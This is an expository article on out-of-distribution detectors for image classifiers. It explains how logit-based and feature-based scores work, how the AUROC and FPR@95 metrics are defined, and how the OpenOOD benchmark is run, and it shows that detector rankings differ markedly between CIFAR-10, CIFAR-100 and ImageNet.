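# The reliability of benchmark rankings of out-of-distribution detectors for images

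## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how benchmarks score them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. It matters in image classification because an ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, gives one of its ten labels to every image, even a picture of an apple. An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually support a new detector by showing that it ranks higher on benchmarks built from CIFAR-10, the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, or the much larger photograph collection ImageNet. A safety monitor watches a deployed model and rejects or escalates inputs on which nobody should trust the model's output. Whether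 a higher benchmark rank is evidence that a detector would work as a safety monitor depends first on what the detector computes and what the benchmark measures.

A classifier's confidence, taken at face value, is a poor guide to whether an input is out of distribution. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a classifier on handwritten digits and tested it on random noise. On average, it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. They warned that a medical diagnosis model could likewise give a confident answer on a case that a doctor should see. A detector lets the surrounding system respond by calling in a person, moving to a safe state or declining to predict, as Müller and Hein (2025) describe in *Mahalanobis++*.

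### What counts as out-of-distribution

An image is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same distribution as the training images and shows one of the classes the classifier was trained to recognize. In these benchmarks, an out-of-distribution (OOD) image shows none of those classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the second release of a shared benchmark and codebase, describes a detector as a rule that flags image x if its score S(x) is at least a threshold λ and accepts it otherwise.

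The definition covers only semantic shift, where an image shows a new class, such as an apple for the CIFAR-10 classifier. It excludes covariate shift, where the class stays the same but its appearance changes through blur, style or lighting. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, since a human annotator would still call it a dog. Under this definition, flagging the photograph is a false alarm, even though the classifier may well misclassify it.

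Anomaly detection and open-set recognition are closely related to OOD detection, and the fields share methods. Anomaly detection usually treats all normal data as a single class and ignores any labels within it. In its standard image benchmark, MVTec-AD, the detector trains on images of defect-free industrial products and must then find faults such as scratches. Open-set recognition has the same aim as OOD detection, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the benchmark's first release, say the two differ only in evaluation. An open-set test splits the classes of one dataset, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and holding back the other four as unknowns. An OOD test uses all of CIFAR-10 as ID and takes its unknowns from other datasets. The OOD design keeps the classifier realistic, but images from another dataset can also differ in style or resolution, and a detector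 can score well by picking up those differences alone.

Benchmarks divide their OOD test sets into near-OOD sets, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD sets, which plainly differ from them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because both datasets are subsets of the same larger collection and show everyday objects. SVHN, a set of house-number digits, is far-OOD. Yang and colleagues define near-OOD sets as having only semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having obvious covariate shift.

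That principle gives little guidance on ImageNet, whose thousand classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted its test sets by how hard existing detectors found them. As a result, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which were outside the far group in the first release, moved into it in version 1.5. "Near-OOD" on ImageNet therefore means roughly "difficult for the detectors that people had already tried" rather than "close in meaning to the ImageNet classes".

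### Logit-based methods

The detectors below are all post-hoc methods, which work on a trained classifier without retraining it. Müller and Hein note that practitioners mostly use them because the best classifiers start from large pretrained networks that few people could train again.

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the C logits f₁, …, f_C into probabilities that sum to one:

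p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_C(x))]

The oldest detector in common use takes the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). With the sign set so that a larger value means a more anomalous image, its score is

S(x) = −max_c p_c(x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in the paper that also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The method works better than the noise experiment suggests because detection depends only on the order of the scores. Probabilities on OOD images may be far too high but still usually lower than those on ID images.

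MSP does discard information. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a three-class classifier with logits 10, 5 and 5 and one with logits 3, −2 and −2 both report a top probability of 98.7%. The maximum-logit score keeps the lost level:

S(x) = −max_c f_c(x)

The energy score does so too, but uses all the logits at once:

S(x) = E(x) = −log[exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_C(x))]

In the three-class example the energies are about −10.0 and −3.0, so the second image now looks more anomalous. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They also show that the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. On ID images the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so the two terms partly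 cancel and MSP shows less of the difference.

ODIN keeps the softmax but changes both its input and its scale. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide every logit by a temperature T, which can be as high as 1,000. All the probabilities then lie close to 1/C, and the order of the images depends almost entirely on how far the top logit stands above the average logit. ODIN next nudges each pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability:

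x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log max_c p_c(x; T))

S(x) = −max_c p_c(x̃; T)

The nudge tends to raise the probability more on ID images than on OOD images, which widens the gap between them. It requires an extra backward pass through the network for each image, and someone has to choose two settings, T and ε.

### Feature-based methods

Just before computing the logits, the network represents each image as a list of several hundred or more numbers, its feature vector φ(x). Feature-based methods measure how far this vector is from the vectors of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) argued for this approach in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, reasoning that softmax confidence can be high for an image far from all training data if the image is also far from the boundary between two classes.

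Their method models each class as a Gaussian cloud of features. It computes a mean vector μ_c for every class and a single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how features spread around their class means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

S(x) = min_c d_c(x)

The inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training features vary little.

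Lee and colleagues added an input nudge like ODIN's and a weighted sum of distances from several layers of the network. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the plain score detected 54.51% of the OOD images and the full version 96.42%, compared with 32.47% for MSP. But the layer weights come from a small model fitted to validation data, and Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues point out in *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) that this tuning uses OOD samples, which a user normally lacks. They kept only the last feature layer, as most later work does, so "Mahalanobis" in a recent table usually means a weaker detector than the one that produced the original results.

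Two repairs of the plain score appear often in rankings. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term:

S(x) = min_c [d_c(x) − d₀(x)]

Here d₀ is the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training images, ignoring their labels. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, explained why subtracting it helps by splitting the distance into a sum over independent directions in feature space. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the two datasets differed in the 120 directions of greatest spread and looked alike in the rest, which were so numerous that they dominated the sum. Subtracting d₀ nearly cancels these uninformative directions, and it raised the probability of ranking an OOD image above an ID image from 74.98% to 81.08%. But the plain distance did slightly better, at 94.42% against 93.09%, on a vision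 transformer (a newer type of network) that Ren and colleagues had pretrained on more data and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

The normalised version, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance:

φ(x) → φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

A shared Gaussian model implies that feature vectors within a class have similar lengths. Müller and Hein found that in many ImageNet models the lengths vary far more than that, and that short vectors receive low anomaly scores whether the image is ID or OOD. An image of a single flat colour produces weak activations and therefore a short vector, so it can be misclassified as ID. After normalisation, only the directions of the vectors are compared.

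The k-nearest-neighbours method (KNN) drops the Gaussian assumption altogether. It stores the normalised feature vectors of training images and scores a new image by the distance to the k-th closest of them:

S(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

Because all the vectors have length one, comparing distances amounts to comparing angles. KNN needs memory to store the features and time to search them. In the timing test by Zhang and colleagues, it was among the methods that can slow down inference by orders of magnitude, while MSP and maximum logit added almost no time.

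### Methods that change activations, and a hybrid

ReAct and ASH alter the feature vector of a test image, pass the altered vector through the classifier's last layer, and then apply a logit-based score, usually energy. ReAct clips every element hⱼ of the vector at a ceiling b, which the user sets from activations on ID images:

hⱼ → min(hⱼ, b)

The idea is that OOD images sometimes produce a few abnormally large activations, which inflate the logits and make the image look familiar. ASH removes a large share of the activations, starting with the smallest, and simplifies the rest. One variant, ASH-S, multiplies the remaining activations by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of the activations before the removal and s₂ is the sum after it.

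ViM combines features with logits. It finds the subspace in which the training features mostly lie, takes the part r(x) of a new feature vector that falls outside it, and adds the length of that part to the energy:

S(x) = α‖r(x)‖ + E(x)

The constant α brings the residual to the same scale as the logits. An image can therefore look anomalous because its features point in an unfamiliar direction or because none of its class logits is large.

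*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 post-hoc detectors and sorts them in much the same way. It puts MSP, maximum logit and energy among the logit-based scores, the Mahalanobis family and KNN among the feature-based ones, ReAct and ASH in an activation- and weight-based group, and ViM in a small hybrid group.

### AUROC and FPR@95

A detector's scores on ID and OOD images overlap, so moving the threshold to miss fewer OOD images causes more false alarms. The two usual metrics summarise this overlap. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image gets a more anomalous score than a random ID image. A detector no better than chance scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts at the threshold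 that accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

Suppose detector A gives five ID images the anomaly scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and five OOD images the scores 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The OOD image has the higher score in 22 of the 25 possible ID–OOD pairs, because 5, 6 and 7 each exceed four ID scores, and 9 and 10 exceed all five. AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 88%. FPR@95 uses the lowest threshold that accepts at least 95% of the ID images, which here means all five. That threshold is 8, and it also accepts the OOD images with scores 5, 6 and 7, so FPR@95 is 3/5, or 60%.

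Both metrics fall short of perfect because of one ID image. If its score fell from 8 to 4.5, AUROC would rise to 100% and FPR@95 would drop to zero. In a real test set with thousands of images, no single image affects the metrics this much, but FPR@95 still depends heavily on the most unusual 5% of the ID images, whereas AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD images.

FPR@95 and AUROC can thus rank two detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues compared energy with MSP, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, energy had a better FPR@95 (35.59% against 48.49%) but a slightly worse AUROC (90.96% against 91.89%).

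The meaning of FPR@95 also depends on which group counts as positive. Liang et al., Yang et al., Müller and Hein, and Rozumnyi et al. treat ID images as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang et al. treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. Tajwar et al. report this quantity as FNR@95 and warn that other authors call it FPR@95.

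A second toy detector, B, shows how much can turn on this.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ID scores | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| OOD scores | 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 3, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| AUROC | 88% | 88% |
| FPR@95, ID positive: OOD images accepted | 60% | 20% |
| FPR@95, OOD positive: ID images flagged | 20% | 60% |

Switching conventions turns B's clear win into a loss by the same margin. AUROC stays the same because swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of the scores preserves every pairwise comparison. FPR@95 figures from the OpenOOD v1.5 tables and from an ImageNet paper are therefore comparable only if they use the same convention, even where both use the same test images. The ID-positive convention has the practical advantage that a user can set the threshold from ID data alone, while the other convention requires a sample of the OOD images that the detector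 will meet.

Some papers add a third metric, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Its value changes with the proportion of OOD images in the test set. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported it because it accounts for this proportion, while AUROC is not ideal when one group is much rarer than the other.

### A benchmark run under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

Before OpenOOD, papers chose their own test sets, and a survey of more than 100 papers by Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the choices. Their protocol fixes the steps of an evaluation. A run with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset begins by training a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, for 100 epochs on the 50,000 official training images. The benchmark repeats this training three times to give an average and a standard deviation.

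Settings such as ODIN's temperature or KNN's k must be tuned on some data, and earlier papers often took that data from the test sets. For ODIN, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD test set and chose the best settings for that set. OpenOOD v1.5 instead reserves 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images as ID validation data and 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images, as OOD validation data. None of those 20 classes appears in the OOD test sets. Each detector is then tested with the settings that gave the highest validation AUROC.

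The detector then scores the remaining 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images and every image in six OOD test sets. The benchmark computes a separate AUROC for each OOD set against the same ID images, averages these within the near group and within the far group, and ranks the methods by the averages. Every dataset has equal weight in its group, whatever its size, so on ImageNet the 5,879 images of NINCO count as much as the 49,000 of SSB-hard.

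| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Source of OOD validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | OpenImage-O |

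MNIST contains handwritten digits, Textures contains surface patterns, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard contains images from 980 classes of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO contains images that its makers checked by hand. OpenOOD removes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images from the CIFAR-10 benchmark because they overlap with the ID classes. Several of the test sets still contain errors.

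ImageNet-1K is the full thousand-class problem, and ImageNet-200 is a subset that takes less compute to train on. For ImageNet-1K, the benchmark uses pretrained classifiers, mainly a ResNet-50, and splits the 50,000 official validation images into 45,000 for testing and 5,000 for tuning. The main ImageNet-1K results come from a single trained network, so they have no standard deviation.

Zhang and colleagues also run a "full-spectrum" version of both ImageNet benchmarks, which adds covariate-shifted images that the detector should accept as ID. These images come from ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (changes of style) and ImageNet-V2 (a fresh sample of photographs). The OOD test sets stay the same.

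The CIFAR-10 run produces the following AUROC averages for the methods described above, apart from Mahalanobis++, which came later.

| Method | Group | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | feature-based | 90.64 | 92.96 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | feature-based | 89.80 | 92.20 |
| ViM | hybrid | 88.68 | 93.48 |
| MSP | logit-based | 88.03 | 90.73 |
| Energy | logit-based | 87.58 | 91.21 |
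| Maximum logit | logit-based | 87.52 | 91.10 |
| ReAct | activation-changing | 87.11 | 90.42 |
| Mahalanobis | feature-based | 84.20 | 89.72 |
| ODIN | logit-based | 82.87 | 87.96 |
| ASH | activation-changing | 75.27 | 78.49 |

Even within one benchmark, KNN ranks first on the near sets and ViM on the far sets. MSP, the baseline that nearly every later paper reported beating, ranks fourth of ten on near-OOD. Energy beats MSP on the far sets, which agrees with the results of Liu and colleagues, who tested mostly on far sets. ODIN trails MSP in both columns, although Liang and colleagues reported a large improvement over MSP with a different network, different test images and settings tuned for each test set. ASH is last in this table by a wide margin but ranks first of the ten when the ID dataset is ImageNet-1K.

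## How far rankings agree between CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

ASH ranks last of ten detectors on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet-1K, but it could be an exception. If the other detectors kept the same order on both datasets, a user could still learn a good deal about ImageNet rankings from CIFAR-10. Measuring how far the two rankings agree requires the full list of methods and a few simple statistics.

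### Measures of rank agreement

Suppose two benchmarks each rank the same n methods. Spearman's coefficient ρ starts from the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of method i:

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / [n(n² − 1)]

Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Because it squares the differences in rank, one method that moves 14 places counts as much as 49 methods that move two places each.

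Kendall's coefficient τ looks at the methods two at a time. Of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, C have the same winner on both benchmarks and R have a different winner:

τ = (C − R) / [n(n − 1)/2]

The share of reversed pairs is easier to interpret than τ. It is the chance that, of two methods picked at random, the one that does better on the first benchmark does worse on the second. At 50%, choosing by the first benchmark is no better than choosing at random.

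Top-k overlap is the number of methods that appear in the first k places of both rankings. On average, two unrelated rankings of 19 methods have 25/19, or about 1.3, top-five methods in common.

Both coefficients give the order of the 12th and 13th methods the same weight as the order of the first two. For someone choosing a single detector, the top-k overlap and the transfer loss matter more. The transfer loss is the number of AUROC points by which the winner on one benchmark falls short of the best method on another. The coefficients suit the broader question of whether methods that rank higher on one benchmark generally rank higher on another.

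### CIFAR-10 against ImageNet-1K

Zhang and colleagues published near-OOD AUROCs on both benchmarks for 19 post-hoc methods. The coefficients below follow from their averages.

| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | Rank | ImageNet-1K AUROC | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.64 | 1 | 71.10 | 15 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 2 | 76.99 | 4 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 3 | 72.08 | 14 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.09 | 4 | 77.14 | 3 |
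| MSP | 88.03 | 5 | 76.02 | 7 |
| OpenMax | 87.62 | 6 | 74.77 | 9 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 7 | 75.89 | 8 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 8 | 76.46 | 6 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 9 | 77.38 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 10 | 55.44 | 17 |
| ODIN | 82.87 | 11 | 74.75 | 10 |
| SHE | 81.54 | 12 | 73.78 | 11 |
| RankFeat | 79.46 | 13 | 50.99 | 18 |
| KL matching | 79.19 | 14 | 76.64 | 5 |
| DICE | 78.34 | 15 | 73.07 | 12 |
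| ASH | 75.27 | 16 | 78.17 | 1 |
| MDSEns | 60.43 | 17 | 49.67 | 19 |
| Gram | 58.66 | 18 | 61.70 | 16 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 | 19 | 72.96 | 13 |

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant that makes the classifier's confidence match its accuracy, then applies MSP. MDSEns computes the Mahalanobis score from several layers, and Gram checks for unusual correlations among activations.

The squared rank differences add up to 824, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 824)/(19 × 360) = 0.28. Of the 171 pairs of methods, 69 (40%) are in opposite order in the two rankings, so Kendall's τ is 0.19. The two top-three lists have no method in common. The top-five lists share temperature scaling and relative Mahalanobis, which is barely more overlap than expected by chance.

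Choosing a detector by its rank on one dataset can lose many points on another. KNN ranks first on CIFAR-10 but scores 71.10% on ImageNet-1K, 7.1 points below ASH and 4.9 points below plain MSP. The gap is larger in the other direction, with ASH 15.4 points below KNN on CIFAR-10.

The coefficient also depends on which methods are compared. MDSEns and Gram rank near the bottom on both benchmarks, which makes the two orders look more alike. Without them, ρ drops to 0.05 and 64 of the remaining 136 pairs (47%) are reversed. Removing KNN and ASH instead raises ρ to 0.55. The first removal is easier to defend, because nobody would use MDSEns, which is at chance level on ImageNet-1K, whereas KNN and ASH are the two methods that a reader of the rankings would pick. Including failing methods can therefore make the rankings look more stable than they are among the methods worth considering.

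Results on the far-OOD sets are similar, with ρ at 0.19 for the same 19 methods. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no method is best throughout, and attributed this partly to inconsistent evaluation in earlier papers. That inconsistency cannot explain the reversals in this table, because Zhang and colleagues ran every method under one protocol, but it may explain why so many authors reported a win.

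### The other pairs of benchmarks

The same calculation works for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. The CIFAR-100 AUROCs for ReAct, KNN and ASH are OpenOOD figures reprinted in *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025). The last column shows how much near-OOD AUROC a user loses on the second benchmark by choosing the detector that won on the first.

| Benchmarks | ρ, 19 methods | ρ without MDSEns and Gram | Reversed pairs of 171 | Shared top five | Transfer loss |
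|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 52 | 2 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet-200 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 54 | 3 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet-1K | 0.28 | 0.05 | 69 | 2 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 21 | 4 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K | 0.69 | 0.58 | 41 | 2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K | 0.83 | 0.77 | 27 | 2 | 1.0 |

CIFAR-10 is the outlier, since the three lowest coefficients all involve it. CIFAR-100 agrees more closely with ImageNet-200 than with CIFAR-10, although the two CIFAR datasets share a source, so the results do not fit the usual contrast between small CIFAR images and large ImageNet photographs. A high rank on CIFAR-10 alone is therefore weaker evidence than a high rank on CIFAR-100, at least for near-OOD detection by post-hoc methods.

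Two rankings can be highly correlated and still differ at the top. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K use the same OOD test sets and have a ρ of 0.83, yet they share only two of their top five methods. ASH and ReAct are the top two on ImageNet-1K but sixth and seventh on ImageNet-200. Much of the agreement comes from the bottom of the list, where Gram, Mahalanobis, RankFeat and MDSEns take the last four places in the same order on both. The transfer loss is low because the best methods on ImageNet-200 have nearly equal scores, so choosing the wrong one among them makes little difference.

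These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the dataset. The rankings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 all use a ResNet-18, but the ranking for ImageNet-1K uses a ResNet-50 that someone else trained with a different recipe. Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K changes the training images, the test images and the network at once.

Changing the network can reorder the methods even when the datasets stay the same. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) lists near-OOD results on ImageNet-1K for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Across the eight established methods with results for both networks, the two rankings have a ρ of −0.26. ASH drops from first to last, with an AUROC of 53.21% on the transformer, while plain Mahalanobis climbs from last to second. Eight methods are too few to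 give the exact value much weight, but these changes show that a ranking on ImageNet means little if the network isn't specified.

Rankings of classifier training methods also differ between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) reports five runs for each of four loss functions. Ordinary cross-entropy has the best near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100, at 80.94%, but on CIFAR-10 its 88.23% is below triplet loss (88.85%) and AP loss (88.80%).

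In the OpenOOD results, temperature scaling looks like a safe choice for near-OOD detection. It ranks fourth on CIFAR-10, third on CIFAR-100, first on ImageNet-200 and third on ImageNet-1K, and it is never more than 2.6 points behind the best of the 19 methods. Its strong results do not extend to far-OOD detection, where it ranks 13th on ImageNet-1K.

### One model and one set of ID images

That fall from third to 13th happens with the same ResNet-50 and the same 45,000 ID images; only the OOD images differ. Zhang and colleagues observed that near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K rise roughly together, so a gain on one group probably helps with the other. The near-OOD and far-OOD rankings of the 19 post-hoc methods have a ρ of 0.42. But the same four failing methods fill the last four places in both rankings, and ρ for the other 15 is −0.17. ViM moves from 14th on the near sets to third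 on the far sets, and relative Mahalanobis from fourth to 14th. ASH and ReAct hold first and second place in both groups. The pattern Zhang and colleagues observed is therefore useful for telling working methods from broken ones, and it fits the top two, but it doesn't help to rank the rest.

Rankings can also reverse between datasets in the same group. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares MSP with centroid–MSP, a baseline that uses a sampled bank of centroids, on the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K. With a ResNet-50, centroid–MSP scores higher than MSP on NINCO (83.44% to 79.95%) but lower on SSB-hard (69.15% to 72.09%). OpenOOD would report averages of 76.3% for centroid–MSP and 76.0% for MSP, which makes the methods look nearly equivalent even though each is about three points better on one of the datasets. SSB-hard also contains some mislabelled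 ID images, which makes its results harder to interpret.

Rozumnyi and colleagues made the broadest comparison with a fixed model, running their 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters. They used the same 48,365 ImageNet images as ID data and varied only the OOD test set. The table gives the best detector on each set, with its FPR@95 (the share of OOD images accepted) and AUROC.

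| OOD test set | Best by FPR@95 | Best by AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | ViM (1.2) | ViM (99.8) |
| OpenImage-O | Mahalanobis++ (5.8) | Mahalanobis++ (98.8) |
| 360OpenSet | Energy with ReAct (11.9) | Mahalanobis++ (97.0) |
| COOD | Mahalanobis++ (13.8) | Mahalanobis++ (96.6) |
| ImageNet-O | Mahalanobis++ (18.0) | Mahalanobis++ (95.8) |
| Textures | Mahalanobis++ (21.2) | Mahalanobis++ (94.1) |
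| Places | NNGuide (25.3) | ViM (94.6) |
| SSB-easy | NECO (30.0) | Mahalanobis++ (92.1) |
| SSB-hard | ViM (33.1) | ViM (92.7) |
| Species | Mahalanobis (40.2) | ViM (88.4) |
| IN1k-OOD | NAC (48.2) | GEN (83.3) |
| CLEAN-OOD | Mahalanobis++ (12.2) | Mahalanobis++ (97.4) |
| NINCO | Mahalanobis++ (16.9) | Mahalanobis++ (96.7) |
| ImageNet-OOD | NECO (18.8) | NECO (96.2) |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Mahalanobis++ (65.0) | Relative Mahalanobis++ (84.2) |

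Seven detectors rank first by FPR@95 on at least one of the 15 sets. Tests on only SSB-easy and ImageNet-OOD would rank NECO, a feature-based score, first of 21 methods. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, however, NECO is 16th, NNGuide (first on Places) is 17th, and ASH-S (a variant of the method that leads the ResNet-50 results) is last.

Yet the winners are far from random. Mahalanobis++ wins seven of the 15 sets, while chance would give each of 21 equal detectors fewer than one on average. By AUROC it wins eight, and only five detectors win any set. A user of this model who knows only that future OOD images will resemble one of these sets has good reason to start with Mahalanobis++. The evidence is a little weaker than 15 sets would suggest, because CLEAN-OOD consists of cleaned samples from the 11 sets above it. A list of winners also doesn't show how badly Mahalanobis++ does on the sets it loses, which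 matters to a user who wants protection against the worst case.

Some of the stability carries over to other networks. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the same detectors on Fi-ImageNet-1k with eight classifiers. For each classifier, a member of the Mahalanobis family had the best FPR@95 or was within 2.3 points of it. The family includes the relative and normalised versions, however, and the best member varies, so choosing the family is safer than choosing the exact formula.

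The ranking also depends on the metric. For the 21 detectors on EVA02-L and Fi-ImageNet-1k, the rankings by FPR@95 and by AUROC have a ρ of only 0.52, although both metrics are computed from the same scores on the same images. Energy with ReAct, for example, is joint fourth by FPR@95 but 15th by AUROC.

Small test sets do not explain such shifts. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of the other 14 sets and ranked the detectors on each sample. The average ρ between a sample's ranking and the full set's ranking was at least 0.95 for every network and dataset. The overall order therefore depends much more on the kind of image in the test set than on which images of that kind are included. The order at the very top of a ranking is less certain, and variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

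### Whether any recent method leads everywhere

Tajwar and colleagues found in 2021 that no method performed best on all 16 pairs of datasets they tested, but they compared only a few methods. A newer detector might still have beaten all the others on every benchmark.

Outlier exposure (OE) comes closest to leading on every benchmark among the methods Zhang and colleagues tested. It trains the classifier on extra images from outside its classes and penalises confident predictions on them. OE has the best near-OOD AUROC on all three benchmarks where they ran it: 94.82% on CIFAR-10, 88.30% on CIFAR-100 and 84.84% on ImageNet-200. On the far-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, however, it scores 89.02%, below plain MSP's 90.13%. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lead on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between its extra training images and Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. The same lead may not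 appear on unfamiliar inputs that do not resemble the extra images.

Later methods have overtaken OE on some benchmarks. RankOOD, by Denipitiyage and colleagues, trains the classifier to put its logits in a fixed order for each predicted class and treats a broken order as a sign of an OOD image. It reaches 85.30% on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, just above OE, but is 4.6 points behind OE on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 behind on CIFAR-100. *AOE* (2026), which revises the labels that OE gives its outlier images, reports a variant that beats OE on both near-OOD and far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the variant gains only 0.02 points on near-OOD sets but 4.6 points on far-OOD sets, where it reaches 86.04%.

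Yahiaoui and colleagues exceed that far-OOD figure on CIFAR-100, reaching 88.65% with BBAS, a post-hoc method applied to an ordinary classifier. BBAS records the range of each monitored activation over clusters of training images and counts how many of a new image's activations fall outside those ranges. An aggregated version weights the counts by the classifier's class probabilities. In their comparison, versions of BBAS have the best far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, but SCALE, a relative of ASH that enlarges activations without removing any, has the best on ImageNet-1K. The best near-OOD methods are BBAS on CIFAR-10, a softmax-based score called GEN on CIFAR-100, and SCALE on both ImageNet benchmarks.

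*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) aims to remove this inconsistency with a method called RAS, which sorts a test image's activations by size and replaces them with the average sorted values from ID images. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, RAS has the best FPR@95 in seven and the best AUROC in five. It misses the best FPR@95 only on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, the combination most papers use for comparison, where it is also fifth of eight by AUROC. The paper compares RAS only with energy and with methods that modify activations or weights. RAS has the highest average AUROC of these on CIFAR-10, 90.24% over the six OOD sets, but Zhang and colleagues' published results for KNN average 92.2% on the same sets. RAS does consistently well against similar methods, but it is not the best detector on every benchmark.

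*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a method based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It reports the best AUROC in its comparisons on the CIFAR benchmarks, including 100% against MNIST digits. The lead does not hold on every test set. With ImageNet-1K as ID data, the method scores 84.16% on NINCO, below the 85.37% that *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports for SCALE on a ResNet-50.

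Many papers avoid addressing the reversals by claiming the best average. For example, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector, FOLD, improves average AUROC by 1.63%. An average is a fair summary only if its weights match the inputs a user expects, and authors weight the datasets differently. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that averaging within the near and far groups first, rather than over all datasets at once, changes CIFAR-100 results by more than one AUROC point.

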